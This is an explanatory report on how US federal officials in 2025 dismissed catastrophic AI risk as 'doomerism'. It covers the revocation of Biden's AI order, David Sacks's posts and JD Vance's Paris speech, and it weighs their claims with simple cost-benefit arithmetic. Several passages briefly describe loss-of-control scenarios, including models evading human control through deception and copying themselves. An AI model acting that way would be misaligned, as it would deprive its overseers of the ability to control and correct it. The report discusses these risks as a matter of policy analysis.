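# How US federal officials dismissed catastrophic AI risk as "doomerism" in 2025

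## What is "doomerism", and which officials used the word?

"Doomerism" is a dismissive name for the expectation that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a disaster, and people who expect one are called "doomers". The word began as internet slang and entered US government use in 2025, the first year of President Donald Trump's second term. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, called people who warned of disaster "doomers". Other officials made much the same complaint in other words. Vice President JD Vance, for example, told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". That year Trump also revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety (EO 14110), and the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race".

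The officials had in mind university computer scientists, campaigners, philanthropists, and some heads of the firms that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. These people's warnings centre on catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI contributes to mass casualties, damage on a comparable scale, or a lasting loss of human control. They usually describe two routes to catastrophe. The first is misuse, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example by making a biological weapon. The second is loss of control, where AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot readily stop them.

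### From peak oil to AI

By 2008 "doomer" was in common use on internet forums about peak oil, the point at which world oil production begins its final decline. Members expected industrial society to collapse, and some changed their houses and diets to prepare. In 2018 users of the anonymous message board 4chan drew the Doomer as a cartoon character, a man in his twenties in dark clothes who has given up on everything. Soon afterwards journalists were using the word for people who thought it was too late to prevent climate breakdown.

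In most of these uses, a doomer is a fatalist, which is a poor description of people who warn about AI. Someone who asks for safety tests or a treaty presumably thinks disaster is avoidable. A few writers on AI, the best known being Eliezer Yudkowsky, do think catastrophe is close to certain on the present course, but even he campaigns for a halt.

People who wanted faster AI development took up the word in the early 2020s. In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced a movement called "effective accelerationism", a play on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that pays for much of the research on AI risk. *Tech Strikes Back*, an essay in The New Atlantis, welcomed accelerationism as an overdue corrective to years of gloom in Silicon Valley. By 2023 the movement's followers were freely calling anyone who wanted to slow AI development a "doomer". In *Why AI Will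 Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that businesses hoping to profit from regulation stand behind the sincere worriers, an argument that officials would repeat two years later.

The label caught on partly because it is insulting. In notes on a podcast interview, Zershaaneh Qureshi describes "doomer" as Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, meaning a passive pessimist who distrusts technology. The neutral term is "safety advocates", meaning people and groups who call for precautions against severe harm from AI. They seldom call themselves doomers, and some object that the word lets a speaker dismiss an argument without answering it. Some people who use the word reply that "AI safety" now refers to a different political programme, and that they know no better short word.

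### The warnings of 2023

Two events in 2023 gave the accelerationists their target. One was on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability or date and proposes no policy. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it in good conscience, so it is evidence that well-placed people took the possibility seriously, but poor evidence that they expected it to happen.

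On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models might cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether by intent or by accident. Kamala Harris, then vice president, spoke for the United States in London that week. The introduction to *Kelsey Piper* (2025), Reason's podcast interview with the journalist, treats Harris's speech and the one Vance gave in Paris fifteen months later as near opposites.

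The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio chaired and which, by his count, more than 100 independent experts worked on. He described its findings to the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. The transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, is a fair sample of what a prominent "doomer" claimed that year. Bengio warned of the concentration of power in a few companies or countries, the use of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, and the loss of human control over advanced systems. He said that AI might one day operate irreversibly outside anyone's control, and that governments should plan for such outcomes "even if their probability is small". He also said that many futures were possible, including very good ones.

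### One word for several beliefs

Officials also used "doomer" for predictions of mass unemployment and rapid AI self-improvement. Struyk's *Trump AI czar hits back at ‘doomer cult’ and mass-unemployment fears* reports that Sacks brought up the "cult" in a June 2025 talk about jobs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had just warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar work within one to five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. In August, Sacks posted on X that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. The post, reproduced in full in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), concerns the forecast that one leading model would improve itself so fast that it left all rivals behind and became a "godlike superintelligence". It also dismisses "apocalyptic predictions of job loss".

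By November Sacks had widened his criticism further, blaming public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich donors (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). As evidence he cited a survey in which 83% of respondents in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweigh its harms. At Davos in January 2026 he complained of a "fit of pessimism" and mentioned state AI laws and a senator's call for a moratorium on new data centres. Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, describes the "doomer mindset" in this context as the view that AI without constraints will be a net negative for humanity, perhaps to the point of societal collapse.

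The label therefore covered four separate beliefs: a forecast about the labour market, a forecast about runaway self-improvement, a general dislike of AI, and opposition to data centres. Evidence against one is seldom evidence against another. If American unemployment is still low in 2030, Amodei's forecast will have been wrong, but we will have learned little about whether a chatbot can help a terrorist culture a pathogen. The survey also groups separate concerns together. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and job loss. The 61% of respondents who did not see more benefit than harm would include a parent who worries about her children's homework but has not predicted a catastrophe.

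This report covers the catastrophic end of this range. It discusses unemployment and the other risks only where an official conflated them with catastrophic risk.

### The officials and their year

Sacks, a venture capitalist, early PayPal executive and co-host of the *All-In* podcast, was White House special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, or "AI czar" in the press. He has since given up the post, but he was still advising the president in October 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump expected to name Director of National Intelligence as AI czar* (2026). Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI according to The Jerusalem Post, had earlier been a partner at Andreessen's investment firm. Michael Kratsios directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Marco Rubio was secretary of state and, from May, also acting national security adviser. Rubio, Sacks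 and Kratsios signed the AI Action Plan.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick oversaw the US AI Safety Institute, which tested new models for the government. In June he renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained of "censorship and regulations" presented as national security, according to the Platformer column *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

Vance gave a speech about AI in Paris (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*). He later spoke mostly about work, in a March speech in Washington (Nextgov, 2025, *‘We shouldn’t be afraid of artificial intelligence,’ Vance advises US workers*) and a summer interview (NTD, 2025, *I Remain Very Skeptical AI Is Going to Destroy Everyone’s Job*).

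Trump signed the orders but left most of the talking about risk to others. His own large attack on the warnings came later. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reported that in September 2026 he called them a "hoax" and part of a "sick conspiracy". "Doomerism" is Basu's word for what Trump was attacking. In 2025, Trump's best-known remark to the United Nations about a technological danger concerned biological weapons. The United States delegation later reminded the General Assembly's disarmament committee that on 23 September he had called on every nation to join in ending their development.

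Kratsios spoke a day after Trump's appeal, at the same Security Council meeting as Bengio. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praises the speech as a firm refusal to let the UN dictate American policy. *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight* quotes him as "totally" rejecting "centralized control and global governance of AI".

| Date (2025) | Who | Act or statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
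| 20 January | Trump | Revokes EO 14110 on his first day in office | Platformer |
| 23 January | Trump | Signs EO 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" | Platformer |
| 11 February | Vance | Speaks against "hand-wringing about safety" at the Paris AI Action Summit | Platformer |
| 18 March | Vance | Tells the American Dynamism Summit in Washington that "we shouldn't be afraid" of AI | Nextgov |
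| 3 June | Lutnick | Turns the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI | Platformer |
| 10 June | Sacks | Dismisses the forecast of 20% unemployment and the "doomer cult" | Struyk |
| 23 July | White House | Publishes the AI Action Plan | Bove |
| Early August | Vance | Doubts that AI will destroy everyone's job | NTD |
| 9 August | Sacks | Posts that "Doomer narratives were wrong" | Marginal Revolution |
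| 23 September | Trump | Appeals at the UN for an end to biological weapons development | United States |
| 24 September | Kratsios | Rejects global governance of AI at the Security Council | Lexington Institute |
| October | Sacks | Alleges a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" | Platformer |
| November | Sacks | Blames the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public distrust of AI | Roytburg |
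| 11 December | Trump | Signs an order against state AI laws | The Jerusalem Post |

Of the statements quoted here, only Sacks's use the word "doomer". Axios covered his August post as news in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), which suggests that his vocabulary had to some extent come to represent the administration's. On 1 July, however, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from the administration's budget bill.

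### Four kinds of claim

What officials said about AI danger sorts into four kinds of claim, and a single speech often mixes them. The examples are invented.

- A risk claim is about how likely or how severe a harm from AI is: "No AI model will help anyone make a biological weapon in the next ten years."
- A cost claim is about what safety rules cost in innovation, money or time: "Compulsory tests will delay every new model by six months."
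- A race claim is that precaution would let a rival, usually China, get ahead: "If American firms stop to test, a Chinese firm will lead by spring."
- A motive claim is about why someone warns or asks for rules: "That company wants licences because its smaller competitors can't afford them."

In his Paris speech, Vance said that heavy regulation might "kill a transformative industry" and that firms asking for rules might be trying to crush future competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when firms shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit. In June, Sacks said China was only three to six months behind in the AI race. In August, he posted a claim about AI risk that can be checked against events.

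A little arithmetic shows where each kind enters a decision. Suppose that *p* is the chance of a catastrophe if the government does nothing, *r* the share of that chance which a safety rule would remove, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens and *C* the cost of the rule. The rule is worth having when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. If the loss is $10 trillion, the rule removes a tenth of the chance, and it costs $20 billion, then it pays for itself once *p* exceeds 2%. (Extinction does not have a sensible price in dollars. The sum only shows which number each argument is about.)

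Suppose an official proves that the rule would actually cost $40 billion. The break-even point rises to 4%, which weakens the case for the rule, but *p* doesn't change. A high cost can be a good reason to reject a rule, but it doesn't affect the size of the danger. A race claim is more complicated because it can bear on *r*. If caution at home lets a more careless foreign rival take the lead, the rule removes less of the danger than its supporters think, and might even add to it. Anyone who argues this accepts that the danger exists.

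Claims about motive concern how far to trust a witness. Suppose you think a danger is 5% likely, and then a company warns you of it. If you believe an honest company would be four times as likely to give that warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, your estimate should rise to about 17%. If you then learn that the company wants to burden its competitors and would have issued the warning either way, the warning is no longer evidence, and your estimate should return to 5%, not fall to zero. Evidence that doesn't rest on the company's word, such as an experiment that outsiders can repeat, is unaffected.

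Adelstein told Roytburg, referring to the donors, that the fact that some wealthy people think a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". It isn't much of an argument for it either. The same reasoning applies to the officials. Sacks came to the White House from a venture capital firm, and venture capital tends to do well when regulation is light. That is a reason to check his claims about risk rather than assume they are false.

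## What reasons were given for revoking Biden's AI order?

Trump, his party and his staff gave their reasons for revoking EO 14110 in four documents between July 2024 and January 2025. We sort these reasons into claims about risk, cost, the AI race and motive. Most of the complaints were about what the order required companies to do, so we explain those requirements first.

### What Biden's order required

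EO 14110 covered many issues besides catastrophic risk. The official text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), takes up 36 pages and lists eight principles, including support for workers, civil rights and privacy. Most of its instructions were for federal agencies. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies the order as applying mainly to government. The main exception was section 4.2, which required developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department.

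Biden aimed that section at "dual-use foundation models". These had to be general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They also had to be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easily modified to do them well. Biden's examples were a model that makes it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, one that automates powerful cyberattacks, and one that can evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The definition covered both misuse and loss of control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses.

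Companies had to tell the government what they were training, who held the finished model's parameters, and how they protected the training and the parameters from theft or sabotage. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, Biden asked for the results of any tests a company had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. On that wording, a company that had run no such tests had nothing to report. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model.

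Nobody can be sure before training a model whether it will be good at making weapons, so Biden's order used computing power as a stand-in. Until Commerce set its own conditions, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication). The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, which suggests the drafters thought specialised biology models could be dangerous at a much smaller size. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second had to report those too. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach the general threshold in about 12 days and the biological one in about 17 minutes. Computing power is still a crude measure, since it misses small models that are dangerous and includes large ones that are harmless.

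Congress had not passed a law requiring these reports, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry to make sure it can supply the national defence. (A separate duty on cloud-computing firms to report foreign customers who trained large models rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.) Conservatives called this an abuse of the Defense Production Act. Adam Thierer, a technology fellow at the R Street Institute, said in its *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree". This objection concerns how Biden acted and is compatible with any view of the danger. Acting by executive order also meant that the next president could cancel the requirements with an order of his own.

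### Two orders, three days apart

Trump undid Biden's policy in two steps, which accounts of the episode often merge.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, EO 14110, on 20 January 2025 in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), also known as EO 14148. He later put the number of Biden orders and memoranda it rescinded at 78, in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. To justify the whole batch, he said that diversity programmes had corrupted institutions, open borders had endangered Americans, and "climate extremism" had raised inflation and burdened businesses with regulation. He mentioned AI only in the title of EO 14110.

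Of these complaints, only the one about diversity programmes is clearly connected to EO 14110. Biden made equity and civil rights one of the order's eight principles, and in support cited a 2023 order on racial equity, which Trump revoked in the same list. But the complaint has no obvious bearing on section 4.2.

Reasons specific to AI followed on 23 January in EO 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave advisers, including Sacks, 180 days to write an action plan. He also told them to immediately review everything agencies had done under "the revoked Executive Order 14110".

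The word "revoked" shows that Biden's order had already ended. Yet the White House fact sheet released the same day as the new order, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), lists revoking Biden's order as something the new order does, although Biden's order had been void for three days. A reader who knows only the fact sheet would think that Trump revoked Biden's order for reasons related to AI, but the document that revoked it gave no such reasons.

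Trump had promised the revocation more than a year earlier, at a rally in Iowa in December 2023. The Washington Times (2024) quotes him as saying he would cancel the order and ban the use of AI "to censor the speech of American citizens".

### Sorting the reasons

The Republican Party (2024) put the promise into its platform the following July, in one of the platform's two sentences on AI. It called the order "dangerous", said that it "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas", and offered in its place AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Six months later the White House reused the sentence about the order almost word for word in its fact sheet, but replaced the reference to left-wing ideas with "onerous and unnecessary government control".

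| Document | Reason | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Republican Party platform | The order "hinders AI Innovation" | Cost |
| Republican Party platform | It imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas" | Political objection |
| EO 14148, White House | Diversity, border and climate policies harmed the country | Not about AI |
| EO 14179, Federal Register | Existing policies are "barriers to American AI innovation" | Cost |
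| EO 14179, Federal Register | The United States must "retain global leadership" | Race, with no rival named |
| EO 14179, Federal Register | AI must be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" | Political objection |
| Fact sheet, White House | The order imposes "onerous and unnecessary government control" | Cost, with a risk claim implied |
| Fact sheet, White House | It would "threaten American technological leadership" | Race, with no rival named |

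None of the four documents addresses how likely or severe harm from AI would be, cites a study, or names a product that the order had delayed. The party and the White House both used the word "dangerous", but to describe Biden's order.

The word "unnecessary" came closest to a claim about risk. In the previous section's arithmetic, "onerous" means that the cost, *C*, is large, while "unnecessary" implies that *p* × *r* × *L* is small, either because the danger is slight or because reports to the government would do little to reduce it. The White House did not make either of these separate arguments.

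The missing evidence shouldn't count for too much, because party platforms and executive orders seldom have footnotes. Biden cited no study for his list of dangers either. When Commerce drafted a detailed reporting rule in 2024, three of its four footnotes cited company web pages about military and security uses of AI, and the fourth cited a count of large models. Officials on both sides mostly made claims without citing evidence. But Biden's reporting requirement was partly a way to find out how dangerous the models were, so a case for ending it should explain why that information isn't worth having.

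The political objection is mainly a complaint about what the rules contained, so it doesn't fit any of the four kinds of claim. It comes closest to a motive claim, since "engineered social agendas" implies that the rules had a hidden purpose. The objection had some basis, because Biden listed bias and disinformation among the harms of AI, and his definition of red-teaming included a search for "discriminatory outputs". A critic might well have worried that officials would use the test results to police what chatbots could say. But the tests named in section 4.2 concerned weapons, hacking, influence over events and self-copying, and of these only influence is closely related to speech. None of the documents explains why Trump didn't keep the reporting duty and drop the rest, as he could have done.

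The race claims lack detail. Neither the fact sheet nor EO 14179 mentions China, though the comparison with China soon became the administration's main argument for speed. All three of the documents about AI make the cost claim, which is also the easiest to test.

### How heavy was the burden?

In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also controls exports, sent a compulsory survey to companies that were developing the largest models or planning to. That September the bureau proposed making the reports regular, in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The proposed rule, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would ask companies to email the bureau every quarter if they were training a model above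 the 10^26 threshold, running a large enough cluster, or planning either within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The rule left biological models to a separate survey.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies crossed the thresholds at the time, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that the work would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour for a lawyer or engineer, which is not low, the whole industry would have paid $1 million a year.

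Suppose, as before, that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and that the reports would remove only a thousandth of the chance of one. At $1 million a year, the rule pays for itself if the yearly chance of catastrophe exceeds one in 10,000. If the true cost was $100 million, 100 times the bureau's estimate, that threshold rises to 1%. So an official who rejected the rule on cost alone would have had to believe either that the danger was very small or that the bureau's estimate was far too low. The best objection to the rule seems to be that *r* was close to zero, because reports prevent nothing unless somebody acts on them.

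The reporting rule also imposed burdens beyond the hours of paperwork. The bureau described the information as "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it, and a leak of a company's training plans could do far more damage than the paperwork. The bureau also expected the rule to cover more companies as the industry grew, although it promised to update the thresholds. Companies may also have feared that reporting would lead to licensing. In the White House's defense, the reporting rule was only one product of EO 14110, and the fact sheet was about the whole order. Even so, reporting was the heaviest requirement the order itself placed on model developers, and its estimated cost was tiny for a frontier lab.

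The White House offered no checkable evidence that Biden's order had slowed anyone down. Its fact sheet said in one place that the order's requirements "would stifle" innovation, which is a forecast, and in another that the order had "hampered" innovation, which is a claim about the 15 months it was in force. Fortune (2025) noted that Trump's EO 14179 also does not name the policies that were hindering AI development.

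OpenAI and AI investors balked at the reporting rule, according to The New Republic's *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions*, which draws on an investigation by the news site The Lever. That is some evidence that they expected the rule to be burdensome, though firms tend to dislike reporting to regulators even when it takes little effort. The article mainly suggests that political donations bought the rule's end. It notes that a company of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave $5 million to a pro-Trump fund nine days before Trump ended Biden's AI policies. But Trump had promised in December 2023 to cancel the order, nine months before Commerce proposed the rule, so a donation in January 2025 can't explain the promise. Money may still have influenced what happened to the rule afterwards, but the order of events alone can't show whether it did.

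### What lapsed, what survived and what was unclear

Biden's instruction to Commerce lapsed on 20 January, ending the presidential mandate for the quarterly reports. According to The New Republic, the proposed rule stayed on the federal regulatory agenda until December 2025, when the administration formally withdrew it. Neither step changed the Defense Production Act, so a later president could ask for the same information under that law for as long as Congress keeps it in force.

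Revoking EO 14110 did not automatically undo the work agencies had already done under it. Trump told his advisers to look through that work for anything that was, or might be, an obstacle to AI dominance, and told agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind whatever the advisers found. Where that took time, agencies were to grant every exemption the law allowed, so a rule could formally remain in place with little practical effect. He gave the budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI. The US AI Safety Institute kept operating under that name until June.

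Trump's EO 14179 tested policies against the goal of AI dominance, but it defined the purposes of dominance broadly, as human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Biden's officials had defended the reporting rule on national security grounds, saying it would show which models the armed forces could rely on and which ones an enemy might misuse. An adviser convinced by those arguments could have kept the rule and still obeyed Trump's order.

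In the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025), the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth could not tell how far work already under way should stop, or whether the revocation affected finished rules based partly on EO 14110. Its examples included a health department rule on medical software and algorithms and the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of export controls that Commerce had issued five days before the inauguration. Commerce dropped the export controls in May. The Bureau of Industry and Security again objected to the burden of regulation, saying the requirements "would have stifled American innovation". It also argued on diplomatic grounds that the rule would have relegated dozens of countries to second-tier status.

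Government scrutiny of frontier models returned in June 2026, when Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess such models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Biden had required companies to submit their own test results but had not asked them to delay a model's release while officials examined it.

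## What did Vance say about risk in Paris?

Trump's January orders didn't estimate how dangerous AI might be. Vice President JD Vance had a chance to do so three weeks later, on 11 February 2025, when he addressed the AI Action Summit in Paris. The summit was the third in a series that Britain had begun at Bletchley Park, and its hosts weren't hoping for a speech about safety. President Emmanuel Macron had already turned the event towards investment and AI adoption, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing by Laura Caroli for the Washington think tank CSIS.

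Vance spoke for about 15 minutes. According to the transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he began by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He then said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that the administration would make sure workers gained from AI.

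### The claims and their support

| Vance's claim | Kind | Support he offered |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" | Cost | Small firms' trouble with EU privacy law |
| An "open regulatory environment" produced America's lead in AI investment | Cost | An estimate of about $700 billion of AI spending in 2028, over half of it American |
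| Power plants and chip factories, not "hand-wringing about safety", will win the AI future | Race, with no rival named | AI's need for electricity and chips |
| People with "an incumbent advantage" very often make the strongest demands for rules | Motive | None |
| Governments, firms and non-profits pushed "social agendas" through AI | Motive | Image generators' historical mistakes |
| AI "will never replace human beings" | Risk, about jobs | AI's most immediate uses mostly supplement workers |
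| Authoritarian regimes have stolen AI and used it for spying and propaganda | Risk, about misuse | A comparison with subsidised cameras and 5G equipment |

Vance did not say whose forecast the $700 billion was. He credited America's expected share of it to light regulation, which may be right, but the claim is hard to reconcile with the White House's complaint that Biden's order had "hampered" innovation. If investors still planned to put more than half of the world's AI money into the United States after 15 months of that order, it can't have deterred them much. A defender could reply that the share would otherwise have been larger, or that investors expected Trump to cancel the order. The forecast of AI investment has no bearing on whether a model could help someone make a weapon, except that more money probably means more capable models sooner.

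Vance's best evidence on cost came from Europe. He said that small firms face endless legal bills under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, and that some of them simply block European users. This is plausible, since a compliance bill that a large company can easily absorb could bankrupt a startup. But the GDPR applies to a huge range of businesses that handle personal data, and his other European example, the Digital Services Act, regulates online content. He named no rule aimed at catastrophic harm and did not mention the EU's AI Act, which had taken effect the previous August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*. Biden's reporting rule was aimed at catastrophic harm, but the Commerce Department estimated that it would at first apply only to large companies.

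The image generators had drawn George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. Vance took this as proof that someone was pushing an agenda, and it is fair evidence that something had gone wrong. But if the developers didn't want a black George Washington, they had released a product that did things they hadn't intended, which is a harmless version of what worries people about more powerful systems.

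Vance's most absolute prediction in the speech was that AI "will never replace human beings". He was clearly talking about jobs, not extinction, because he went on to criticise industry leaders for their "fear of replacing workers". His only support was that the most immediate uses of AI mostly help people do their work, but present uses can't show what AI will never do. Near the end he took a more cautious position that is much easier to defend, refusing to believe that AI would "inevitably" automate the workforce away.

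Vance named no company when he said that incumbents were asking for rules, and at least one may not have been. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Sky News at the time of the summit that Europeans "don't have to regulate more".

### Did he say that catastrophe was unlikely?

Vance used the word "risk" in some form three times in the speech, never for harm that AI might do. He said that conferences like the one in Paris tended to be "too risk averse", described firms "risking massive fines", and feared that overregulation would stop innovators "taking the risks necessary to advance the ball". He did not say that catastrophic harm from AI is unlikely, and he didn't mention the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio's panel had published a week earlier.

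Vance's line about "hand-wringing" came in a passage on electricity, just after he complained that some of America's friends were deindustrialising and driving reliable power off their grids. He presumably thought the worry was useless or overdone, and it would be odd to hear the line as anything but a dismissal. Taken literally, however, it's a claim about how to win, and a country could build every power plant it needs and still have good reason to worry about what its models can do.

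Some press summaries made Vance sound blunter than he was. Dawn (2025), a Pakistani newspaper, reported him as saying that "pro-growth AI policies" should come before safety. In the transcript, he promises to encourage pro-growth policies but doesn't explicitly rank them above safety. The paraphrase is close to the speech's overall message, but it states a priority that he only implied.

### The sabre and other concessions

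Vance ended with a story about a sabre he had held the day before, which had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but serve liberty and prosperity in the right ones. He then put AI among the things "that could be conceived of as dangerous". The wording is guarded, but comparing AI to a weapon suggests he did not think it harmless.

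He also admitted that concerns about safety don't all "go out the window, but focus matters". He had made a firmer commitment earlier in the speech, when he accused authoritarian regimes of using stolen AI for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He said the administration would "block such efforts, full stop", protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and stop adversaries from getting "AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". That last phrase comes closest of anything he said that morning to describing a catastrophe. Taken at face value, it means that AI systems could one day endanger the whole population.

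These concessions cover only part of the danger that safety advocates describe. Vance worried about misuse by hostile governments, so he wanted to keep the technology away from them. That does little to stop an American, or anyone else with a paid account, from asking an American model for help with a pathogen. The sabre comparison also leaves out loss of control, because a sabre does nothing until somebody picks it up.

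South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, gave a fuller account than Vance at the Security Council meeting he chaired that September. According to the United Nations transcript, he first recalled Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of today's AI to a cute tiger cub, which may grow into a companion or into a predator that devours its owners. He then talked about a knife, which is a tool in a chef's hands and a menace in a robber's. Vance's sabre resembles the knife, but he used no image like the tiger cub.

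### The argument step by step

Put in order, Vance's reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. AI could bring a new industrial revolution, with higher wages, better health care and stronger national security.
2. Excessive regulation could stop that from happening.
3. Calls for safety rules often come from established firms that stand to gain from them, so governments should treat those calls with suspicion.
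4. If free countries hold themselves back, they endanger their liberty as well as their economies.
5. Governments can't give everything their full attention at once.

Conclusion: governments should concentrate for now on the opportunity, and avoid precautionary rules.

Vance's argument about priorities needs a sixth premise that he never stated, which is that safety rules would prevent more good than harm. All five of his premises could be true even if AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years, but very few people would then accept his conclusion. If the chance were one in a million, most people probably would.

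Some made-up numbers show how much depends on the chance that a rule would wipe out AI's benefits. Suppose AI will bring $20 trillion in benefits and a proposed rule has a 1% chance of wiping them out. The rule's expected cost is then $200 billion. If it would also cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth, it is worth having only if that chance is above 20% to begin with. So a person who takes the first two premises seriously can oppose the rule and still be quite worried about AI. This is the best version of Vance's case, and it's reasonable. But if the rule has only a one in 10,000 chance of wiping out the benefits, its expected cost falls to $2 billion, and it's worth having once the chance of catastrophe passes 0.2%.

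Vance did not say how large the danger was or how likely any particular rule was to ruin the industry. On the second point, he said only that excessive regulation "could" ruin it. The word "excessive" doesn't help, because people disagree about which rules are excessive.

A supporter could defend the missing premise by arguing that a catastrophe is very unlikely, that rules would do little to prevent one, or that governments can safely write the rules later. Each argument needs its own evidence. Vance's appeal to focus "now" on the opportunity suggests that he had the last argument in mind, but he didn't make it.

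The premise about attention is also weaker than it looks. Ministers have limited time, but the officials who approve power plants are not usually the people who would test an AI model for its knowledge of viruses. A government can do both with some money and staff.

### Two refusals to sign

The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's declaration. The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada's office has 58 countries on it, including China and India, as well as the European Union and the African Union Commission. The signatories committed to widening access to AI, making it "safe, secure and trustworthy", sustaining innovation, and cooperating on governance. On safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on the risks to "information integrity". They did not mention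 biological weapons or loss of control. The declaration barely touched on catastrophic risk, so a government could refuse to sign it without denying that risk.

Washington declined to explain its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS says the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. If so, their objections had little to do with how dangerous AI might be. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Oxford professor John Tasioulas looked for the explanation in Vance's speech and its call to seize opportunities. His inference is sensible but unconfirmed.

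The British government explained several times why it had not signed the declaration. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found that it had too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street had also talked about "opportunity and security" on the day itself. According to The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025), a spokesman denied that Britain was following Washington, saying, "This isn't about the US."

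Some observers were unconvinced by Britain's stated reason for not signing. Tasioulas thought that Britain was partly aligning itself with the United States. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. But the stated reason does fit some of what Britain did. It signed the summit's separate agreement on cybersecurity, and days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Britain said it refused because the declaration didn't address security enough, while the Americans reportedly objected to parts of its content.

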